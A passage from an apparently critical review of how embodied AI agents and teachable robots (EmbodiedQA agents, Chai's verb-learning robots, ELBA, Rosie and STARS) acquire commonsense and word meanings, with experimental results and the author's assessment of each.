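When the wearer walked in a straight line while turning their head from side to side, Gemini 3 Flash described the route as a zigzag 60 percent of the time. It apparently mistook the camera's rotation for movement of the body. Its accuracy on questions about direction fell from 73 percent for straight routes to 41 percent for routes with two turns, while people's fell from 100 to 90 percent.

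Models also tended to treat objects out of view as absent. If a chair came into view halfway through, they concluded that it had not been in the room before. Any of these models would presumably state, if asked, that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them, but they don't apply this basic commonsense knowledge to what they see. This failure fits the diagnostic claim only in part. It is specific and concerns everyday knowledge, but researchers already knew that objects persist.

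The maps in the question-answering systems partly make up for this weakness. When Du and colleagues took away the agent's view of its map, its success rate on a set of simulated household tasks fell from 64.6 to 48.0 percent.

### Knowledge the agent brings with it

An agent that finds the dishwasher learns where it is in one house, using the fact, learned in pretraining, that dishwashers are usually in kitchens. During the task, the model's weights stay fixed and only the map and stored images change, so the agent uses commonsense knowledge from pretraining but doesn't acquire more.

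A longer-lasting memory doesn't necessarily change this. Du and colleagues built an agent that can keep its memory of a home from one task to the next. In one run, it noticed a piano while looking for a dresser and went straight back to it when a later task was to find a piano. Keeping this memory raised its success rate over a series of searches from 59.4 to 66.5 percent, but knowing where the piano is in one home doesn't help the agent find one in another.

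In one experiment, Ren and colleagues trained the model itself further on 300 of their questions, and its success rate on the other 200 rose from 56.2 to 68.1 percent. This gain on new questions came from labelled examples, not from the robot's own exploration.

ASENA, a language model that controls a robot by writing programs, is a better test because it saves notes and useful programs in a workspace that it can consult in later houses. Cheng and colleagues never change the model's settings, so any improvement has to come from the workspace.

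Their most dramatic result is on following route instructions, where success rose from 72 to 98 percent over ten rounds of practice. But the agent practiced on the same 100 routes each round, received feedback based on the correct results, and could save the action sequences it had used, so much of the improvement could be memorization.

For question answering, sixteen copies of the agent each practised on 50 questions from HM-EQA and 50 from MT-HM3D, a set about comparing several objects. The copies reviewed their performance, and a separate program merged their notes into a shared workspace for the next round. Cheng and colleagues then froze the workspace and tested it with the model set to do little reasoning before acting.

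| Workspace | HM-EQA (%) | Share of steps | MT-HM3D (%) | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 70.9 | 0.153 | 64.8 | 0.101 |
| After 4 rounds | 73.4 | 0.136 | 66.5 | 0.091 |
| After 9 rounds | 75.8 | 0.147 | 65.5 | 0.116 |
| After 17 rounds | 74.8 | 0.127 | 64.9 | 0.076 |

After 17 rounds, the agent used fewer steps on both sets. Its accuracy rose about four points on HM-EQA but had returned to its starting level on MT-HM3D. Even if the test used all 500 HM-EQA questions, each HM-EQA score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain much of the gain. The practice questions included 398 from HM-EQA, which would leave few unfamiliar ones for testing. The record score of 81.2 percent came from the same final workspace with more reasoning, but there is no matching score from before practice. A version that Cheng and colleagues designed by hand scored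 78.8 percent.

The claim that the agent acquired commonsense knowledge depends mostly on what it wrote down. A note that people often keep spare towels in a hall cupboard would be commonsense knowledge gained from experience, provided the model didn't already know it, and could help in an unfamiliar house. A note to check both sides of a room before answering would be a search technique. Cheng and colleagues describe the changes to the workspace as new routines and refined guidance, which sounds more like technique, and they leave testing the saved skills on new tasks to future work. Researchers can, however, read such notes directly, unlike a neural network's weights.

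## Teaching robots the meaning of action verbs through dialogue

The question-answering agents had no one to talk to while they learned, but interactive task learning adds a teacher. Chai and colleagues use a definition from a 2018 book chapter by Tom Mitchell and four co-authors. Under this definition, an agent is doing interactive task learning if it gets better at a task through experience that consists of sensing, acting and communicating, and that involves other agents as well as the physical world.

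Chai's group studies a form of interactive task learning in which a person teaches a robot by talking to it and showing it what to do. They study it because a new robot has no information about its owner's house, no large dataset covers that house, and few owners would let a robot learn by trial and error when it could break their dishes.

Chai, Cakmak and Sidner, in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, imagine an elderly couple who buy a robot named Mia. Katie asks Mia to grind an onion. Mia doesn't know the word "grind" and asks for help, so Katie tells it to cut the onion in two, put both halves in the blender and press the button at the top. Mia observes what happens to the onion and connects "grind" with that change. Later it can also grind a carrot, if it knows what a carrot is.

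### A lesson in making smoothies

Chai and colleagues give a longer example, in which a teacher shows a robot how to make a smoothie. The teacher tells the robot to cut a few strawberries, and the robot asks how. The teacher explains that it should put them on the cutting board and slice them into pieces. The robot says it can't see a cutting board, so the teacher picks one up to show the robot. Next the teacher says to add the strawberries to the blender, and the robot asks whether the teacher opened the blender first.

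The teacher took the lid off during the demonstration but never mentioned it. To ask the last question, about the lid, the robot has to know that strawberries can't get into a closed blender, and so realize that the spoken instructions left out a step.

At the end, the robot has a plan in the form of a tree. "Make smoothie" branches into cutting the strawberries, opening the blender, adding the strawberries and turning the blender on. The cutting branch divides into putting the strawberries on the board and slicing them. The robot also records the result of each step, first that the strawberries are on the board and then that they are in pieces. It can now make a smoothie if it can physically carry out each step.

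The slicing step in the tree includes a knife, although nobody in the conversation mentions one. Linguists describe a verb by the roles that go with it, such as the thing acted on, the instrument and the destination. With "take", people often leave out where the thing comes from and almost never say where it should go. Chai and colleagues call these unstated parts implicit roles. The robot needs them to act and has to work them out from what it sees, such as the knife in the teacher's hand.

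The smoothie lesson illustrates what the group is aiming for. Their experiments tested parts of it separately.

### A verb as a goal

"Slice", "open" and "fill" are result verbs, which name a change of state. "Run" and "laugh" are manner verbs, which describe how somebody does something. Chai's group has worked mainly on result verbs, because a robot can treat the result as a goal. (Rosie, another group's agent that learns tasks from instruction, also works with goals.)

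The robot reaches its goal with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of basic movements leading from the present situation to the goal, using a description of what each movement requires and changes. If the robot has learned that a filled cup contains water, the planner can work out new movements when the next cup is in a cupboard, where movements memorized for filling one particular cup would fail.

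Suppose the robot hears "fill the cup with water" and doesn't know "fill". The teacher breaks the task into steps: pick up the cup, move to the sink, put the cup down, turn on the tap, and so on. If the robot doesn't know one of these steps, the teacher breaks that one down too, if necessary into movements as basic as closing the gripper. Afterwards the robot compares the room with how it was before. Three things about the cup have changed, and the robot takes all three together as the meaning of "fill":

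Has(cup, water) ∧ In(cup, sink) ∧ ¬On(cup, table)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". So the robot now represents filling a cup as reaching a state in which the cup contains water, is in a sink and is not on a table.

This is much too specific. In a room with a water cooler but no sink, the planner can't satisfy the second condition, so it finds no plan. It also can't determine that this condition was unimportant.

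### Does a full cup have to be in the sink?

Earlier systems kept only one goal for each verb. In *Incremental Acquisition of Verb Hypothesis Space towards Physical World Interaction* (She and Chai, 2016), the robot keeps a set of goals, from the most specific to the most general. It starts with everything that changed, removes one condition at a time, and runs the planner after each removal. If the plan is exactly the same as before, the robot keeps the more general goal. Otherwise, it discards that goal and any more general version of it.

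The table shows how this works for the cup, assuming the planner's only method for getting water into a cup is to put it in a sink and turn on the tap.

| Goal | Plan | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Water in cup, cup in sink, cup off table | Carry cup to sink, turn on tap | Starting point |
| Water in cup, cup in sink | The same | Yes |
| Water in cup, cup off table | The same | Yes |
| Water in cup | The same | Yes |
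| Cup in sink, cup off table | Carry cup to sink | No |

Without the condition about water, the planner leaves out the tap, which suggests that the water was the goal. The example in She and Chai's paper has a fourth condition, that the robot is holding the cup, but the procedure is the same.

When the robot hears "fill" again, it has to choose one of the goals it kept. It scores each goal with a weighted sum of six features and adjusts the weights whenever it learns the correct actions. One feature is how much of the goal is already true, because people seldom ask for something that has already happened. Another is whether the robot has carried out the same verb with the same objects before.

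She and Chai tested this on 991 commands in simulated homes, each paired with a sequence of actions that a person had supplied. They trained the robot on 793 of the commands and tested it on the other 198. When the robot's plan was too far off, the program, rather than a live teacher, gave it the recorded actions to learn from.

They scored each plan by dividing the number of changes it shared with the person's actions by the total number of different changes the two produced. For example, if the person's actions left the cup full, in the sink and off the table, while the robot's left it full and off the table, the score would be 2/3.

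The best version averaged 0.418, significantly better than an earlier system by Misra and others that kept a single goal for each verb. Comparing versions of the new system is more informative, because they differed only in the choice of goal. A robot that used only the over-specific starting points scored lowest, and one that always used the most general goals scored in between. Details such as the sink therefore often hurt performance, but a robot does worse if it always ignores them.

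Recording every change in the room, even to objects the command didn't mention, also helped. This fits with what Chai's group found about implicit roles.

A score of 0.418 is still low, and some of the errors weren't caused by the verbs. "Take" and "turn" ended above 0.55, while "put" stayed below 0.4. Among the examples for "put", She and Chai found commands like "put the pillow on the couch", where the software had failed to identify the couch. More examples probably wouldn't have helped much, since the scores for these common verbs levelled off after about eight.

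This comes closer to what the diagnostic claim requires than EmbodiedQA did. A robot that can't fill a cup where there is no sink lacks a specific piece of knowledge, namely that the sink is incidental to filling. Someone compiling a database of common sense probably wouldn't write that down. She and Chai also gave the robot a way to make up for the gap, and its scores improved. But they attribute the problem to how the earlier systems stored verbs, so they may well have predicted it without watching a robot fail.

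### Slow teaching and good questions

The outcome also depends on how the teacher teaches. She, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Back to the Blocks World*, had people teach a robotic arm new verbs using toy blocks. In one condition, teachers gave one step at a time and made sure the arm had done it correctly before going on. In the other, they gave all the steps at once. According to Chai and colleagues, teaching one step at a time took significantly longer, but the robot then planned better when using the verbs in new situations. This is probably because the teacher could correct a mistake before the next step. An uncorrected mistake leaves the robot with the wrong "after" state to compare with its "before" state, so it learns a wrong meaning.

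A robot can also prevent such mistakes by asking. In an example from *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication* (She and Chai, 2017), a teacher shows a robot how to boil water and then sets the pot on a heat pad. Because the pot's position has changed, the robot might conclude that boiling something includes putting it on a heat pad. It asks whether it should do that, which the 2016 system could only try to infer, and the teacher says it doesn't have to.

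Teachers can also volunteer such information. Anyone demonstrating a recipe has to add the dry ingredients in some order, and a robot may infer that the order matters. Chai, Cakmak and Sidner point out that a teacher who says "in any order" doesn't have to demonstrate the step several ways.

Too many questions would annoy the teacher, so She and Chai used reinforcement learning to teach the robot when to ask a question and which one to ask. The robot earns 100 points for completing the task. It typically loses 1 point for a yes-or-no question if the answer is yes and 2 if it is no. It loses 6.5 points for an open question, such as "Which is the cup, can you show me?", because an earlier study had found that people ask yes-or-no questions about 6.5 times as often as open ones.

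She and Chai also made the robot's perception unreliable. In the 2016 experiment, the robot had a perfect description of the room. Now each fact came with a confidence between 0 and 1, and they varied how reliable these numbers were. The table compares the new robot with the 2016 system, which learns from demonstrations without asking questions. The scores measure the same overlap as before, on 179 test commands.

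| Perception | Demonstrations only | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.426 | 0.468 |
| Fairly reliable | 0.273 | 0.431 |
| Less reliable | 0.168 | 0.411 |
| Random | 0.163 | 0.347 |

With fairly reliable perception, the robot asked an average of 4.7 questions when learning from a demonstration and 3.7 when carrying out a command. A hand-written policy that kept asking until nothing was left to confirm needed 7.8 and 6.8 questions and scored slightly lower, at 0.404. A robot that chose its questions at random scored 0.113.

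The large gains in the lower rows probably have little to do with verbs. Many of the robot's questions were about the room, such as whether the microwave door was open, and it could keep asking them while it carried out commands. The 2016 system had to rely on its faulty perception throughout. In the first row the robot's perception has no errors, so the rise from 0.426 to 0.468 better measures how much questions improve its understanding of the verbs. Even that figure may overstate the improvement, because the robot could also ask about the goal just before acting.

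Still, testing the acquisition claim requires this kind of comparison between an agent that could interact and one that only had demonstrations. Its main weakness is that the teacher was a program that looked up the answers in the dataset. The agent never had to learn from a human teacher, who might get bored, misunderstand a question or give a vague reply.

### ELBA: asking when confused

*ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023) presents a later agent that asks questions in a richer simulated world. The agent was trained on TEACh, a collection of over 3,000 conversations between people doing household tasks in AI2-THOR, the simulator that IQA also used. At every step, it assigns a probability to each possible next action and object. It acts if one action is clearly the most likely, and considers asking a question if many are about equally likely.

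To generate questions, one network first predicts the next subgoals, such as "pick up potato". The program extracts possible answers from these, here "potato" and "pick up potato", and another network writes a question to fit each answer. The agent then adds a question and its answer to what it knows, and asks the question only if this reduces its confusion, so it has the answer before it asks. It can also use fixed templates such as "Where is the [object]?", but the program answers these with information from the simulator, so the agent never asks a person.

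| Measure | Without questions (%) | With questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, familiar rooms | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Conditions met, familiar rooms | 15.7 | 19.2 |
| Tasks completed, new rooms | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Conditions met, new rooms | 3.3 | 3.8 |

A task may have several individual requirements, called conditions. Asking questions helped a little on every measure, but the agent still failed at about 94 percent of the tasks in new rooms.

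A version restricted to template questions asked about 44 questions per task on average. When it asked at every third step instead, it asked 102 and did better. A human teacher would find either number tiresome. Some questions were also poorly timed. When the task was to put all the salt shakers in a cabinet, the agent asked what colour the cabinet was before it had picked up a shaker.

Shen and colleagues call this "learning by asking", but the agent uses each answer only for the current task, so ELBA is weak evidence that an agent can acquire lasting knowledge by asking questions.

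### What slicing does to a cucumber

She and Chai's robots learned from demonstrations how the action a verb names changes an object. Chai's group also wanted robots to start with some of this knowledge, which they call physical causality knowledge. An example is knowing that slicing a cucumber leaves it in pieces. Verb dictionaries for computers, such as VerbNet and FrameNet, list who does what to whom but don't describe how the world is different afterwards.

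Chai and colleagues recount that in 2016 Gao and others in the group collected common verb-noun combinations from the kitchen and had crowd workers describe the effects of the actions. The group identified eighteen dimensions of change, including size, shape, colour, texture, temperature, solidity, visibility and attachment. The list builds on a classification of adjectives, because many result verbs express change along a scale that adjectives describe. "Heat", for example, expresses a change from cold to hot.

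Such knowledge can help a robot find the things a sentence is about. Suppose it hears "slice the cucumber" while watching a person in a kitchen, and its camera is tracking several objects it can't identify with certainty. Slicing changes attachment, so the robot looks for one object that turns into several. If the long green object does that and the bowl doesn't, the long green object is probably the cucumber. Gao and others tested one method in which they told the robot which kind of change to look for with each verb, and another in which it learned from examples how to use the signs of change. Both significantly improved its ability to match words to objects.

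Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018) reversed the task in *What Action Causes This?*. A program gets a picture of a result and has to name an action that could have caused it. Given a picture of cucumber pieces, it should answer "cut cucumber". The robot in the smoothie lesson needs the same ability to infer, from an open blender, the step that the teacher didn't mention.

For each combination of verb and noun, the group's dataset, *Physical Action-Effect Prediction*, has an average of 15 pictures of the right result and 15 of the same kind of object in some other state, such as a cucumber that is still whole. Without the second kind, a program could do well by recognizing cucumbers and guessing what people usually do to them, much as the question-only baselines guessed in EmbodiedQA.

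Labelling pictures of effects takes a lot of work, so Gao and colleagues started with as few as three labelled pictures for each combination and added web pictures that nobody had labelled by hand. Chai and colleagues report that the web pictures were a useful supplement and see great potential for extending the method to new combinations, but they concede that the predictions still needed to improve.

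Chai's group has since returned to the idea with current methods. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on nearly 490,000 examples, each with a picture, a description of an action and a picture of the result. The networks could already process images but not words. Some were trained only to describe the action from the two pictures. Others spent half their training on a different task, such as predicting the "before" picture from the "after" picture and the description.

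This exercise made verbs quicker to learn. With it, a network got halfway to its final performance on verbs after about 340 training steps instead of 500, and on nouns after about 470 instead of 490. The network learned result verbs roughly 30 percent sooner but manner verbs no sooner, which makes sense because two still pictures show that a banana is now in slices but not how anyone moved the knife. The descriptions also had to match the results. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among results that started from the same picture, the networks' choice of words depended less on which result they saw.

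The contrast between kinds of words was less clear at the end of training, when manner verbs had gained about as much as result verbs. When Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with frames from real videos, nouns benefited about as much as verbs.

This result is mixed evidence for the acquisition claim. It supports the view that a learner learns what "slice" means sooner by predicting what slicing does. But the networks learned from pictures, without slicing anything or speaking to anyone. In the main experiment, the "after" pictures came from an image-editing program that had learned from other pictures what sliced bananas look like. If before-and-after pictures are enough, a learner may not need to interact to get this sort of knowledge.

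### Common sense as a condition of being taught

Teaching a robot common sense by talking to it seems circular. Teachers leave out whatever they find obvious, so the robot would already need the common sense they are trying to teach in order to understand the lesson.

Chai and colleagues propose starting the robot with knowledge from crowd workers about what actions do. Once at work, the robot would add to this from the web, further crowdsourcing and the people around it. The imaginary robot Mia likewise arrives with general knowledge of household chores, the ability to recognize common objects and skills such as grasping. A technician then drives it around the house and teaches it how the cabinets open before Katie mentions onions.

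In principle, this avoids the circularity, since each lesson builds only on what came before it. Katie can explain "grind" because Mia understands "cut", "put" and "press", just as someone who knows horses and stripes can learn about zebras from a description. People also seem to start with some seed knowledge, if infants have some intuitive physics before they can talk.

The problem is that most of the physics in She and Chai's experiments was built in. Their planner used ready-made descriptions of what each basic movement changes, so the robot didn't have to discover that an open tap puts water into a cup. Even the procedure that separates the water from the sink works only because the planner has this knowledge. The robot learned which of the situations it could already describe is the one people mean by "fill". That is useful knowledge of language, but the designers had supplied the common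 sense behind it.

The seed also limits what the robot can learn later, because it describes the world with a fixed list of terms such as "has", "in" and "on". A cup with a spoonful of water in it "has" water, so the robot would count the cup as filled. More lessons won't correct this mistake unless the robot can learn a new term for how full a cup is. She and Chai name the fixed list as a limitation and leave learning new terms through interaction to future work.

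Questions could help the robot find out what it is missing, but asking some of them requires common sense. The robot could generate the heat pad question without knowing what heat pads are for, by listing everything that changed and asking whether each change matters. The blender question is harder, because a robot that doesn't know what lids do has no reason to ask it. Nothing would prompt the robot to ask about a step it never saw. If the teacher washed the strawberries before the lesson began, the robot will make smoothies from unwashed fruit until someone corrects it.

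## Rosie: an agent that learns tasks from instruction

When Rosie hears an unknown verb, it asks the teacher for the goal, and then for one step at a time until it reaches that goal. She and Chai's robot, by contrast, had to work out for itself which changes mattered when a teacher filled a cup. John Laird, Shiwali Mohan and colleagues built Rosie at the University of Michigan. They call their method situated interactive instruction because the teacher and the robot share a workspace and either can start an exchange.

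The original Rosie was a robotic arm above a table of foam blocks. Parts of the table stood for a pantry, a stove and other places in a kitchen, and a block on the stove counted as cooked once Rosie turned the stove on. The teacher typed to Rosie and could point to a block by clicking on it in the camera image.

Laird, Mohan and colleagues explain in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* that Rosie starts with little knowledge of its world. It can parse simple English and carry out basic actions, such as picking up a block, and it has built-in descriptions of their effects. It represents objects as having a colour, a size and a shape, but has no words for particular colours, sizes or shapes.

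### Soar's memories

Rosie runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a general-purpose program for remembering, deciding and learning that researchers use as the basis for particular agents. Four of its memories matter here:

- Working memory holds the current situation, for example that a red cylinder is on the table and the pantry is closed.
- Semantic memory holds lasting facts, such as which range of colours goes with the word "red".
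- Episodic memory holds snapshots of working memory in order, so Rosie can look up how the table was before a lesson.
- Procedural memory holds if-then rules for choosing and carrying out actions.

Sometimes Rosie's rules don't determine what to do next. This is called an impasse in Soar, and Rosie tries to resolve it by searching through possible actions or asking the teacher. When its reasoning produces an answer, a mechanism called chunking traces which facts the answer depended on and stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions. When those facts all hold again, Rosie can apply the rule without repeating the reasoning.

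### "Orange", "triangle" and "left of"

Mohan, Mininger and colleagues (2012), in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, describe how Rosie learns adjectives, nouns, prepositions and verbs.

When Rosie hears the adjective "orange", it asks whether this is a colour, a size or a shape. The teacher says it is a colour and shows an orange block, and the vision software stores the block's average amounts of red, green and blue. Rosie later decides whether another block is orange by comparing it with the stored examples. It learns the noun "triangle" in the same way, using the block's outline from above. The resulting classifier can recognize a triangle but contains no information about what an object is for.

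Rosie learns prepositions by comparing the positions of two objects along three axes. Suppose the teacher puts a square directly to the left of a circle and says that it is "left of" the circle. Rosie stores everything that is true of the pair, including that neither is further back on the table, so its first definition of "left of" is too strict. The teacher then shows one square to the left but further back, and another to the left but further forward. Rosie now accepts any position on the front-to-back axis. It also records distances, which matter for words like "near".

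Rosie associates a verb such as "store" with a goal and a policy, which is a set of rules for choosing the next action in each situation.

### From "store the red cylinder" to a rule

*Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) works through a full lesson. The teacher types "store the red cylinder". Rosie finds no goal for "store" in its semantic memory and asks for one. The teacher answers that the goal is for the red cylinder to be in the pantry and the pantry to be closed. Rosie then asks what to do, and the teacher tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry. Rosie carries out each step before asking for the next.

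At this point it has only a record of three actions that worked once. To get general rules from them, it has to explain why they worked:

1. It retrieves from episodic memory the situation before the first step, when the cylinder was on the table and the pantry was closed.
2. It simulates the three steps, using its built-in descriptions of what each action changes, and finds that the result matches the goal.
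3. Chunking traces which facts made each step useful. Closing the pantry completed the goal because the cylinder was already inside and the pantry was open.
4. Soar stores those facts as the conditions of a rule.

The rule for the last step, and the one for recognizing that the task is finished, look like this, where *o* is any object Rosie has been told to store:

in(*o*, pantry) ∧ open(pantry) → close the pantry

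in(*o*, pantry) ∧ closed(pantry) → stop

Rosie leaves out the cylinder's position on the table and its colour because the explanation didn't use them. It replaces the cylinder itself with a slot that any object can fill, since the command mentioned it. The pantry wasn't in the command, so Rosie keeps it as a fixed part of what "store" means. This is how it handles the implicit roles that Chai's group found people don't state.

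Explaining the steps also keeps Rosie from copying unnecessary ones. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) gives an example in which a teacher who wants a cylinder moved to the garbage first has Rosie put it in the pantry and pick it up again. The rules Rosie learns leave out this detour. Rosie also skips opening the pantry if it is already open when something has to be stored there.

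But as with She and Chai's planner, programmers had supplied the effects of each action, so Rosie learned no physics from the lesson. The teacher also had to say that the pantry should end up closed, which people would rarely mention when asking someone to put something away. Without that instruction, Rosie would have stopped with the cylinder inside and the door open.

### How much teaching Rosie needed

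The table shows how many examples Mohan, Mininger and colleagues' version needed, on average, and how well it then did.

| What Rosie learned | Examples needed | Correct afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each colour | 1 | 100 |
| Each size | 1.5 | 100 |
| Each shape | 12.9 | 96 |
| Each preposition | 3.2 | 94 |
| Each type of verb command | 1.3 | 100 |

After two examples of moving one thing to the right of another, Rosie could carry out all 64 versions of the command that the blocks and places allowed. In a test that mixed every kind of word, it began 24 exchanges with the teacher over the first command because it knew none of the words. It began fewer over later commands, until the teacher only had to give the command.

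Rosie could reuse what it learned for one task in others. Mohan and Laird taught it seven tasks in a row, beginning with "place", which means picking an object up and putting it down in a given position. "Store", "stack" and "cook" all involve placing something, so Rosie needed fewer instructions for them than when they erased its memory between tasks.

Rosie could also do without some of the teacher's steps. When Mohan and Laird let it search four actions ahead, it still had to ask for the goal, but it then worked out for itself how to store an object, though this took much more computation.

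Later versions of Rosie learned more than forty games and puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, from descriptions of the legal moves and the goal. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger and Laird (2022) taught Rosie to patrol a simulated barracks in a single training episode.

This is better evidence for the acquisition claim than EmbodiedQA or IQA provided. After a lesson, Rosie understands sentences it couldn't understand before, and it applies them to blocks and starting positions that weren't in the lesson. But it mostly acquires language. Mohan and Laird point out that their version couldn't learn that "store the eggs" and "store the rice" call for different places, because it had one goal for "store" with the pantry built in. The acquisition claim is about everyday knowledge of this sort, such as knowing that eggs go in the fridge.

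### What people do when they teach

In these experiments, the teachers answered Rosie's questions and made no mistakes, apart from unnecessary steps that the researchers deliberately added. Ordinary people teach in a less orderly way. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) asked ten people to teach a simulated robot to build a wall from blocks, also the opening request in Ortiz's physically embodied Turing test. Ramaraj played the robot, following a script based on what systems like Rosie can learn, and the participants knew this.

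Ramaraj and colleagues sorted the teachers' intentions into five types: giving new information, adding to what the robot had already learned, testing the robot, correcting it, and revising their own instructions. One teacher built a blue wall, then scattered the blocks and told the robot that this was not a blue wall. Another gave an instruction and immediately cancelled it.

Lessons on the same task took between 46 and 223 turns. A doctoral student of English literature began by teaching colours and shapes, and moved on to building only once the robot could recognize a wall. A participant with a background in robotics started building straight away and let the robot learn "block" and "next to" along the way.

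Rosie asks questions to fill gaps in its own knowledge, so it can't reliably tell whether a teacher is giving an example or setting a test. Ramaraj and colleagues propose that a robot should infer the purpose behind each utterance, using an existing theory of how partners form shared plans, but they didn't build such a robot.

The lessons also contain small cases of unstated knowledge. One teacher defined a wall as "a line made up of multiple rectangles" without saying that the rectangles should touch. The participant with the robotics background said to put each block directly next to the last, but only later added that the blocks should form a horizontal line.

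### Getting goals from a language model

A kitchen holds dozens of objects, and Rosie would have to ask about each kind. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) describe a successor to Rosie that got suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, while learning to tidy a simulated office kitchen with 30 objects out of place. This agent could learn a separate goal for each kind of object, which avoids the problem with the eggs and the rice.

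When the teacher supplied the goals and the agent searched for the steps, the lesson took 40 instructions and 603 words. When GPT-3 suggested the goals and the teacher approved or rejected them, it took 70 instructions but only 360 words, because 43 of the instructions were just yes or no. Without a teacher to check the suggestions, the agent achieved only 54 percent of its intended goals. It tried to close a bin that had no lid and put empty bottles in the fridge.

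GPT-3 was much better at steps than at goals. In the versions of the agent that asked it for both, 96 percent of its steps were right the first time. When the agent asked it only for goals, the teacher accepted 30 percent of them. Rosie could often find the steps by searching, so it needed GPT-3's help more with goals.

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, therefore had the agent vet the suggestions itself. Their method, STARS, works like this for each object:

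1. The agent describes the object and where it is, for example a mug in the dish rack, and GPT-3 generates several likely goals.
2. The agent simulates using each goal. It checks that it can parse the sentence, that it can see everything the sentence mentions, and that it can pick up whatever has to move.
3. If a goal fails, the agent sends it back with the reason, such as "Rack is not grabbable", and GPT-3 generates new ones.
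4. GPT-4, a later model, selects the most reasonable of the goals that passed.

With human oversight, the agent then asks the teacher whether the selected goal is right. If the teacher says no, the agent offers the next goal, and the teacher has to state one only after rejecting them all.

The table compares STARS with the earlier method, which had no such checks. The completion figures are for the agent working without oversight. With oversight, both methods completed every task, as expected when a teacher corrects each mistake, so the useful comparison there is how much the teacher had to say.

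| Task | Method | Completed without oversight (%) | Instructions without oversight | Instructions with oversight | Words with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | Earlier | 52.5 | 14 | 92 | 403 |
| Tidy kitchen | STARS | 77.5 | 14 | 65 | 127 |
| Store groceries | Earlier | 66.7 | 6 | 29 | 92 |
| Store groceries | STARS | 94.4 | 6 | 22 | 44 |
| Organize office | Earlier | 35.7 | 6 | 41 | 184 |
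| Organize office | STARS | 92.9 | 6 | 22 | 60 |

The 14 instructions in the kitchen name the task and its parts, and total 76 words. Oversight of STARS added 51 instructions and 51 words, so the teacher seems to have said only "yes" or "no" each time. The teacher accepted 69 percent of the goals, which works out to 35 of 51. Afterwards the agent could tidy the same kitchen when told only "tidy kitchen", without consulting the teacher or a language model.

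Most of the improvement in the kitchen came from checking and repairing GPT-3's suggestions, over 70 percent of which were unusable. Generating more suggestions without checking them didn't help. These are old models, and current ones would probably make fewer unusable suggestions.

From the kitchen results, Kirk and colleagues also found that the selecting model lacked some context, so they told it to assume that dishes on the table or counter are dirty, that bottles and cans are empty, and that non-perishable food belongs in the pantry. Completion without oversight then rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent, which supports their diagnosis.

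Kirk and colleagues added all three assumptions at once, but only the one about dirty dishes is clearly common sense. The one about the pantry is a preference. The researchers had also written the dirty dishes into the experiment themselves when they decided where each object should go. So the agent's mistakes showed that it needed the knowledge, but didn't reveal anything its designers had never thought of.

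### Teachable robots of 2025 and 2026

Language models have since come to handle more of the conversation. *VAL* (2023) still used one only for narrow jobs, such as picking out the action and its objects from a sentence, and stored what it learned in a form people can read. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) notes that systems like VAL typically don't connect what they learn to continuous movement or to the timing between partners.

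Several newer systems do control physical robots. In *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026), a language model plans a task for a two-armed robot and lists the questions it needs answered. The questions go first to three other language-model agents. One has a description of what the robot can do, one has the procedure for the task, and one has everyday knowledge. Each answers only what follows from its own text and passes the rest on, and any questions left over go to a person. The robot then carries out the plan with movements it has learned by imitation.

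Chen and Zhou (2026), in *WCM*, present a robot agent that can reason, talk and move at the same time. A user can interrupt it, correct it or teach it a difficult task, and its model trains on both the lessons and its own attempts. Its success rate averaged 73.8 percent across nine real-world tasks, including a long one it had learned through teaching. That is a good result for physical robots, but the average doesn't show how much the teaching added to what the model could already do.

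Users can also teach a robot before it moves. In *ProVox* (2025), they teach new behaviours to a language-model planner beforehand because time with the physical robot is expensive.

### Which drawer?

If general knowledge can come from text, the teacher mainly has to supply what is particular to the household. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) imagine a robot chef that would have to learn things on the job such as a map of the kitchen, where the family keeps its tools and food, and how they like their meals.

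Lindes and Skiker also asked ChatGPT where to store a dozen things in a simulated kitchen. Most of its answers were sensible, but it put potatoes in the fridge and listed a house plant under perishable food, errors they blame partly on the categories in their prompt. For a fork, it suggested a drawer and listed all nine drawers in the kitchen. Common sense can't narrow this down much further, so somebody has to tell the robot which one is "the silverware drawer", or the robot has to open them and look.

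Rosie could find out where the forks are now by looking, but preferences are harder to observe. Kirk and colleagues give the example of cereal, which some people keep in the cupboard and others in the pantry. Rosie couldn't tell from an empty cupboard which a user prefers, and a better language model wouldn't have that information either.

Some households also give phrases their own meanings. In *SIL* (2025), a user teaches a robot that "repeat previous task" means going back to its starting point and drawing a circle. The robot couldn't have learned this from text. But this knowledge is private to one household and would be wrong in another, so it is almost the opposite of commonsense knowledge, which nearly everyone shares.

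## Language models trained on text, tested in physical worlds

Rosie's successor could query GPT-3 about where mugs and bottles belong because people have written a great deal about kitchens. Storks and colleagues had expected text to be a poor source of such knowledge, since people rarely state what everyone knows. Researchers can now test that prediction on language models trained on much of the web.

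Most recent models have also learned from images, so good results from them wouldn't show that text alone would have been enough.

### Scores on the written tests of 2019

Two tests from the time of the survey are still in use. In HellaSwag, a model reads the start of a short description of an activity and picks the most sensible of four continuations. WinoGrande is a large collection of puzzles like those in the Winograd Schema Challenge, each with two possible answers.

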